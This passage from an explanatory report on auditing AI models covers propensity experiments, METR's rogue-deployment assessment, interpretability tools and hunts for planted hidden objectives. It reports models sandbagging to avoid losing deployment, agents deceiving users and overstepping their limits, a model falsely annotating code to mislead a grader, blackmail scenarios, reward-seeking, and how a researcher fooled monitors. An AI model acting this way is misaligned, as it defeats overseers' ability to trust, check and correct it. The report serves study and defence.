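Li and colleagues want developers to publish a detectability score beside each safety result. This would take little effort and would at least show readers which results to distrust, though not how the model would have behaved if it had mistaken the test for real use.

### Measuring a tendency by changing the setting

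Researchers who study misbehaviour often build elaborate scenarios to provoke it. If a model resists being shut down in one of these, it may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that a similar one could have pushed the model into almost any behaviour. The rate of resistance could be the same either way. Removing only the shutdown threat from the scenario would help to distinguish these explanations.

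*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale at AISI. The researchers built 11 workplace scenarios, each with an opportunity to do something the people in charge wouldn't approve of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can bury a recommendation to discontinue it. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the scenarios, including whether the AI was under threat, whether its goal conflicted with the company's, and the date. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

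Each feature's effect was measured by how much it multiplied the odds of misbehaviour. A rise from 1% to 2% therefore counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%, since each roughly doubles the odds. Instructions and conflicts between goals had some of the largest effects. When giving the AI a goal or a conflict made a clear difference, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time, which suggests a fairly general tendency.

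Whether misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect on how the models behaved. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' behaviour, though they acknowledge that the cue was subtle and the models may have missed it. Features that should matter to a strategic agent explained about half of what the statistical model could explain, and this share showed no clear trend as the AI models became more capable.

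More capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict of goals. In the scenario with the largest effect, recent Claude models failed to send a time-sensitive email because they stopped to ask the user for clarification. This was arguably appropriate, since sending the email would have meant joining an office dispute.

The study also addresses a problem that was common in earlier work. At first the models almost never misbehaved, so the researchers had to adjust the scenarios until they did. If a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves often, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will tend to fall even if the threat had no effect. This happens because the researcher picked a version with an unusually high count. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this by making their adjustments on random combinations of features and models. Their comparisons are more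 trustworthy as a result, but the scenarios are as artificial as before. The results show what pushes models towards misbehaviour, but they can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

### Was the model confused, or did it know?

Suppose a company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. The agent may have made a mistake, misread its instructions or deliberately weakened the monitoring, and each would need a different remedy. In 2026 researchers began to practise telling such cases apart, which they called "model incrimination". They read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then change the setting so that the model would behave differently under each one.

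One case was a mathematics test given to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. According to a document the model was shown, the developers would remove its mathematical knowledge instead of deploying it if it scored above 50%. The model sometimes got answers wrong on purpose, which looks like self-protection, but its reasoning was full of uncertainty about whether the user wanted a low score. So the researchers made the user's wishes clearer without telling the model to do well. In one version, they presented the passage about consequences as something the model was never meant to see. The underperformance nearly disappeared, and the same changes also worked on OpenAI's o3.

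The researchers concluded that confusion explained the behaviour of both models. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed. In that study, o3 had underperformed when a high score would stop its deployment or make it lose knowledge, but not when a high score had other consequences. The critic argued that if o3 had merely been confused about what the user wanted, the other consequences should have confused it too. The first group replied that the prompt included a sentence giving the purpose as seeing whether the model could be deployed, so only a threat to deployment would clash with it. The critic then presented results showing the same pattern with that sentence removed. The first group accepted that this met their objection and withdrew the wording of their conclusion about o3, but not the one about R1.

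The critic's argument is stronger because, in any such investigation, an effect that needs two causes will disappear when either one is removed. A model with some tendency to protect its own deployment may act on it only when its instructions are ambiguous. Clarifying them then stops the behaviour but leaves the tendency in place. The critic also suspected that some combination of changes will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, which would make it easy for a developer to explain away bad findings. The reply was that the researchers had designed their changes for R1 and then tried them on o3 without further adjustment. That is a fair defence against the charge that they tried changes until some worked, but it doesn't address the problem of two causes.

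A change can also fail to work as intended. R1 still underperformed in 35% of runs after being told that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability, because it gave more weight to the document about consequences. In another case, the researchers recast a serious test as a casual guessing game, and a model's cheating fell from 77% to 57%. But when they read its reasoning, they found that it had started treating the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating for a new reason. AISI found that models often cheat without writing anything about it, so this check won't always be available.

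In comments that a reader posted, Claude pointed out that every investigation in the research ended in an explanation less alarming than the original behaviour. That may be because most of the models had no worrying motives, or because the method is better at ruling out such motives than at finding them. A game like the one Taylor and colleagues ran, in which one team plants a motive in a model and another has to find it, would help show which is true.

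### What METR found at four developers

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover ability, tendency and safeguards separately.

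METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When facing hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The Hugging Face attack two months later broadly fits these findings, since the agents were mainly trying to score on a test.

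METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its findings describe the models of February and March 2026, so by December they are better evidence about method than about current risk.

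METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and artificial demonstrations, which seems right given how easily models recognise tests. It relied more on recorded incidents, including the 44 in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping and deception, and in five the agent's deception could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

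The incidents aren't a representative sample. METR picked 18 from its own tests because they were interesting, and companies taking part in the assessment shared two more anonymously. Of the 24 from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will have more incidents on the list, so these counts can't be used to compare how often different companies' models misbehave. The incidents show that agents sometimes do these things, but not how often. METR adds that it can't rule out much worse cases that companies missed or didn't report.

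To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. METR therefore thinks current models would find such an attack very hard to carry out, because they have to reason in writing to solve difficult problems. This is compatible with AISI's finding about cheating if a long campaign against the monitors requires a written plan and a quick shortcut does not. In that case, a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning would be better protected against long campaigns than against quick shortcuts.

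## What the model's internal structure can show

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't catch a shortcut that the model takes without writing about it. But the network still has to compute the answer, and an auditor with enough access can examine that computation directly.

Sharkey and colleagues hoped that auditors who understood the algorithms inside a network could predict its behavior in untested situations. They hoped auditors could perhaps also show that a network lacks a particular capability, and gave an example involving dangerous pathogens. Since 2023, researchers have made some progress on predicting behavior and very little on proving that a capability is absent.

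### Reading a network and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called activations for every token, and each list is often thousands of numbers long. The activations depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one request to the next.

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains on activations. To build a lie detector, for example, the auditor collects activations from replies known to be honest or dishonest. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and labels the reply a lie if the total passes a threshold. If the probe works on new replies, the activations contain information that correlates with lying. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have picked up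 something else that the lies in the sample had in common.

Other reading tools don't need labelled examples. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the network into the next words the network would predict if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features from a large learned dictionary, such as a feature that is active on text about AI regulation.

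A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers score like this:

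fraction of variance explained = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

To find out whether the model actually uses what these tools read, an auditor has to intervene, as with any other causal claim.

| Method | What the auditor does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a classifier on labelled activations | The activations contain the information |
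| Logit lens, sparse autoencoder, NLA | Translates activations into words or features | A hypothesis about what the activations represent |
| Ablation | Removes an activation, for example by setting it to zero | The behaviour depended on that activation |
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run into another | That activation carries a difference that matters between the runs |
| Steering | Adds a chosen pattern to the activations as the model runs | Pushing the activations that way changes the behaviour |

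The talking toy that refuses a request only if it contains the word "help" makes a convenient example of patching. Suppose its network has two internal units. Unit *a* is 1 if the request contains "help", and unit *b* is 1 if the request is dangerous. The toy refuses whenever this score is above zero:

refusal score = 4*a* + 0*b* − 2

In the safety test, every dangerous request contains "help" and no harmless one does, so *a* and *b* always match and a probe on either unit sorts the requests perfectly. The auditor, who doesn't know the formula, runs one dangerous and one harmless request, then reruns the harmless one, copying in one unit's value at a time from the dangerous run.

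| Run | *a* | *b* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | −2 | Answers |
| Harmless request with *b* copied in | 0 | 1 | −2 | Answers |
| Harmless request with *a* copied in | 1 | 0 | 2 | Refuses |

Only *a* affects whether the toy refuses. Once the auditor works out that *a* responds to "help", they can predict that the toy will answer a dangerous request without that word, even though the test contained no such request. An auditor who had stopped at the probe on *b* would have been falsely reassured, because the network detects danger but its refusals don't depend on it.

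Backup causes complicate this. If the score used whichever of *a* and *b* was larger, setting *a* to zero during a dangerous request would change nothing, because the score would use *b* instead. The auditor would have to set both to zero. A real model has dozens of layers, each with thousands of unlabelled activations, so finding the right ones to change is most of the work.

### Looking for a planted objective

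In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025). The model's hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model, describe how it got this aim. It first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. An auditor has to find the motive behind these habits, which is harder than noticing the habits themselves.

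*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the team that failed was the one without access to the weights and training data. This suggests that white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs, helps auditors. The result doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because only one team lacked them and the successful teams also had the training data.

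In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of winning, at least one would produce a correct answer about 75% of the time, but a system pooling their answers would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

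Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. But the sparse autoencoder helped only when researchers had trained it on the same data as the target, including the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect it may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search that data.

The researchers therefore trained their NLA on generic text and gave some agents no access to the target's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these agents won 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the NLA, even those with other interpretability tools. This is cleaner evidence that a model's internals can reveal something the auditor couldn't otherwise find. However, the agents with the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, on a model whose flaw the researchers had planted themselves.

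### What made the targets harder

AuditBench covers more kinds of flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of one open model with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

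| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without examining the model's internals. White-box tools, which do examine them, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but slightly worsened the investigator's performance on the models trained most strongly against confessing.

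Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. The stronger anti-confession training, which penalised confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers, made both kinds harder to audit. The average success rate across all the tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest.

The investigator often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had found. One model cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering, by contrast, often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

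Internal evidence was more useful in auditing a model biased against AI regulation. The investigator noticed the bias in only one of 16 runs on its own, but in eight when a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about regulation and it knew what to ask. Internal evidence should work roughly this way in an audit, although the investigator did better with two of the tools that only wrote prompts, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs with each.

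These rankings may not last. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried a better method of honesty steering on the AuditBench models that had learned from documents. The investigator found about 83 to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. The original tool therefore did poorly at least partly because of its design. However, models that learned from documents are the easier targets, so this result is only weak evidence about models that learned by example.

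Audit results also depend on the test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman. All three of their white-box tools helped uncover a bias about race, but steering made the auditor worse at uncovering one about age. When the auditor had no such tools, its success closely tracked how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

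In two older sets of test models, Wang and colleagues found that crude training had damaged some models' general abilities, and that the logit lens tended to recover less from the damaged models. In their own set, this relationship depended on the bias and was sometimes reversed. A tool's score on such models therefore depends partly on how the models were made, and nobody knows which method produces flaws most like those that arise by accident.

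### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Auditing games usually compare a few fixed bundles of tools. Goyal, Cen and Ho varied three resources independently: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had. Their auditor was a probe, in the form of a small neural network, and its number of parameters served as the measure of computing capacity. They trained it 64 times at each combination of resources, on three tasks.

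| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models | Reply text, word probabilities, activations at six depths | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

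Hidden layers are the layers between a network's input and output. The probe received the layer nearest the output first, and each level of access included everything in the levels before it.

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the rates at which it approves loans for men and women. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

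In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives one query but returns the model's response to another. To make the substitute hard to spot, the researchers chose the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They measured success by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or computing capacity it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details of the query that later layers discard. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

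In the lie detection tests, language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to detect the lies without access to those instructions. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger never raised the AUROC by more than 0.035 when it had the most data.

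| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Full access also helped more on Mistral than on Gemma. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma from the text alone, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A rule based on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

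Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can make up for having less of one by having more of the other. In lie detection, an auditor without access to the hidden layers did nearly as well with thirty times as many transcripts, scoring 0.90 against 0.92. For Mistral, more data could make up the whole difference. In the manipulation task, no amount of extra data helped an auditor who saw only predictions. A company that wants to protect its model's internals could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but the same offer would not help an auditor looking for manipulated answers.

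The exchange rates themselves shouldn't go into a regulation. The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and have fewer than a thousand weights. Their first hidden layer is one step from the input, which may make a swapped query much easier to spot than in a model with dozens of layers. The lie detection task used large models but only one kind of lie for training. Its auditor also had thousands of correctly labelled examples, which a real auditor seldom has.

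The study also treats access as only the ability to read activations. It doesn't measure what an auditor gains from changing activations, examining the weights or fine-tuning the model. Patching and restoring hidden abilities require these kinds of access, so the study may understate the value of fuller access.

### Probes that don't transfer and explanations that persuade

When Goyal and colleagues tried their lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The detectors did no better than guessing when a model gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

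Probes with access to hidden layers usually generalized worse to other kinds of lie when they were trained on more transcripts. This is probably because they had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which the other kinds often lacked. A probe that works on a familiar form of deception therefore gives an auditor little reassurance about unknown forms.

Taylor and colleagues found another weakness when they ran a game with deliberately underperforming models. Deception probes correctly flagged an underperformer across many tests, which made them more useful than reading transcripts. But they raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors struggled to tell which alarms to trust.

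Plain-English explanations are easier to use than a probe's score, but also easier to believe when wrong. One NLA explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat as training continued. Claims were more reliable when they concerned a text's theme rather than its details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

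Another worry is that the tool might just reconstruct the surrounding text and miss the activations' deeper content. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "text inversion" and describes it as the usual objection to such methods. It also notes that an auditor will often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, and that training a new NLA for every copy would cost more than the audit.

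Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did see NLA explanations that quoted the text, but their best evidence that the tool does more than that comes from an intervention. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its standing instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random steering. This supports the explanations' account of that one choice, though in a similar experiment, steering changed a planned rhyme only about half the time.

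*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an extended version of the tool that produces fewer false claims, works better on long transcripts and can use activations from several layers and positions. In the paper's tests, training improved performance on every auditing task at first, but extended training could hurt performance on some of them, so a tool that rebuilds activations more accurately is not always better for auditing.

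### Internal evidence in release reviews

Anthropic has used these methods in its reviews of new models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, which they later found.

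The review also looked at how Opus 4.6 handled a rigged calculator. The correct answer to a sum was 491, the calculator returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the calculator. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive, which would have been hard to tell from the transcript alone.

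The most important use so far is probably detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26% of problems in the common coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

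These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of those tokens did. On the blackmail test, this method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

The review found an instance of apparent deception by Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The model was told not to use macros in a piece of software, but it used one and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, says that interpretability tools regularly revealed signs of concealment and rule-breaking while the model was misbehaving. Anthropic also tested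 the model's alignment for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal evidence indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. If that is right, teaching the model what counts as reckless would probably not be enough, because it already represents the difference between reckless and acceptable actions. The evidence of awareness is only sound if researchers labelled the model's internal patterns correctly, which outsiders can't check from the report.

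In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's release review. They prepared five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work but not to hide the sabotage. A human reviewer correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs within two hours, with help from an AI agent that generated about 2,100 test transcripts per model.

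The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but averaging obscured it. This exercise relied on behaviour, so it doesn't show how well internal evidence would expose a saboteur that had learned to hide, the case where auditors would need that evidence most.

Outside assessors have had fewer opportunities to study models' internals. Taylor and colleagues at AISI used white-box tools on models prepared for an experiment. METR's investigators couldn't examine the internals of the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had encrypted it.

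### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The auditor runs an NLA-equipped agent that would find one 15% of the time if it existed and never raises a false alarm. If the agent finds nothing, the probability becomes:

(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

The clean result has barely changed the probability that the model has a hidden objective. A tool that finds 90% of hidden objectives would lower that probability to about 1.1%, but only if the audited model resembles the ones on which researchers measured that rate.

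This is still far from proving that an objective or a capability is absent. If an NLA explains 60 to 80% of the variance, the knowledge the auditor didn't find could be in the rest. The choice of layer matters too. In the hidden-objective game, an NLA at a middle layer picked up the idea of reward-model bias, but NLAs at a later layer of the same model didn't. An auditor who had looked only at the later layer might have concluded that the idea was absent.

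Even a complete map of the weights wouldn't settle the claim in the pathogen example, because a document in the prompt might supply information about pathogens that the weights lack. The claim would have to cover the whole system and anything its users can give it.

White-box access can therefore be useful without proving that something is absent from a model. Auditors can use internal evidence to detect manipulated answers that outputs alone can't reveal, find questions they wouldn't have thought to ask, and help separate explanations that fit the same transcript. For many other purposes, outputs are enough. But even AuditBench's best black-box tools need permission to bypass the usual chat format or write the start of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

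An auditor should ask for the access that the question requires. Estimating a fairness gap takes many queries, while a lie detector may need only one layer of activations. To test whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour, the auditor has to change the activations while the model runs, or get the developer to do so and return the results. In the second case, the auditor also needs a way to check that the developer made the change.

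## Finding the causes of behaviour in training

An auditor who changes a model's activations may find an internal pattern that makes the model delete files. The auditor can then ask which training stage, reward or set of examples produced that pattern, and whether the model would still delete files if that part of training had been left out.

Two stages of post-training matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

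Auditors have four main ways of looking for a cause in training.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints | Copies of the model saved during training | Running the same tests on several copies |
| Search the training records | The data, the model's practice attempts and their scores | Running a classifier over everything and checking a sample by hand |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training examples | Heavy computation for an approximate answer |
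| Retrain without the suspected cause | The data, the training code and a place to restart | Up to the price of the original run, several times over |

### Dating the change

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If the finished model deletes unused files and the last checkpoint before RL doesn't, the cause probably lies in the RL stage. An auditor with 64 checkpoints may need to test only about six, by halving the range each time, provided that the behaviour appeared once and stayed. Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

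The date when a behaviour first appeared gives the auditor a shortlist of possible causes, which is everything the developer changed around that time. Finding that date requires a test that can tell the checkpoints apart. For example, a model may give honest answers because its developer wants honesty or because it has learned that graders reward honesty, and the two look the same as long as graders do reward it.

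Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Here, "believes" means that the model has absorbed the information and acts on it. They studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training.

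The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

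| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The method requires reversing both preferences at once. It failed in preliminary experiments, where the researchers changed the documents about only one authority. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Documents about one authority had changed the behaviour of a model trained to please another. Putting the grader and the leadership in direct conflict prevents this inference.

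A general improvement in absorbing documents is unlikely to explain the late checkpoint's behaviour. The researchers also ran tests on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set authorities other than the grader against each other. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the results of contests that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied from test to test.

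On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its usual rate, probably because they all discussed honesty. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The figures also don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published checkpoints from before and after RL. This was a course project on a different model with a different training history, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that RL always produces reward-seeking. It also shows that published checkpoints are useful, since vigji could run the experiment without needing permission.

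### Why a trait spreads

A behaviour can become visible long after its cause began to act. Suppose a habit appears in one attempt in a thousand, and attempts that include it score slightly better, so each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.01.

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts with the habit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 13% |
| 700 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

The pressure was the same from the start, although an auditor comparing checkpoints might date the change to around round 500 and look for a cause in what the developer did that week.

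*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a way to measure such pressures. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively why a trait becomes more or less common during RL, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. The aim is to help developers identify which pressure favours a bad trait, so that they can change that pressure instead of correcting the behaviour it produces.

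The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An example with the same invented factor of 1.01 shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that is rewarded in only one kind is reinforced in ten rounds, so its odds rise by about 10%. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all 100 kinds, so its odds rise about 21,000-fold. If all 1,000 rounds had used the one kind of task that rewards the habit, the odds of both would have risen equally.

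*Physics of RL*, an earlier piece, reached a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplies the diversity it needs to win by a roughly constant factor.

This is awkward for developers, because adding variety is the standard way to correct narrow bad habits. The rise that Højmark and colleagues saw in o3 fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because they followed only one training run, without comparing it to a less varied one.

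### Searching the training records

The arithmetic of selection also affects what an auditor should look for in old training records. The auditor should check both how often an agent did something similar, as METR's proposal for investigating incidents suggests, and whether those attempts scored better than other attempts at the same tasks.

Suppose a developer has kept ten million practice attempts, and in 2,000 of them an agent attacked something outside its task. A classifier that catches all 2,000 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only one in six flagged attempts will be a real attack, so someone has to read a sample to identify the real ones. If the real attacks average a score of 0.6 and other attempts at the same tasks average 0.4, training was probably reinforcing the behaviour. If the attacks average 0.3, training was probably discouraging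 it, and the auditor should look for the cause at an earlier stage.

Searching the training records can be cheap. For 10 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, processing all 100 billion tokens at ten cents per million would cost $10,000. But the search is possible only if the developer kept the attempts and their scores, and higher scores for attempts that show the behaviour don't by themselves prove that training caused it.

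Text searches also miss what the model didn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that around 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading. To look for such signs, an auditor needs either a checkpoint on which to rerun the episodes or activations that the developer recorded at the time.

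A more basic difficulty is that the examples responsible for a trait may not resemble it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated three traits that Google's Gemini had after SFT but other models did not: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Developers often use an existing model, called the teacher, to write the answers for SFT. Engels and Nanda found that date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher.

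They found small sets of prompts for which training on a different teacher's answers removed these two traits, while dropping the prompts from the training data did not. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher, possibly because their prompts rarely touched on it.

Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples or features of the data pass on the traits after filtering. The filter might miss mild versions of the behaviour, or a model might pick up a teacher model's traits from text on unrelated subjects. In either case, an auditor who searched the SFT data for blackmail and found none would be wrong to rule out SFT as a cause.

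### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if the developer removed one training example, without retraining the model. They don't require the example to look like the behaviour. The usual formula is:

change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

- θ is the list of the model's weights, and *n* is the number of training examples.
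- *f* is the behaviour as a number, such as the log-probability that the model deletes a certain file.
- *z* is the example to remove, and *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's error on it, known as the loss.
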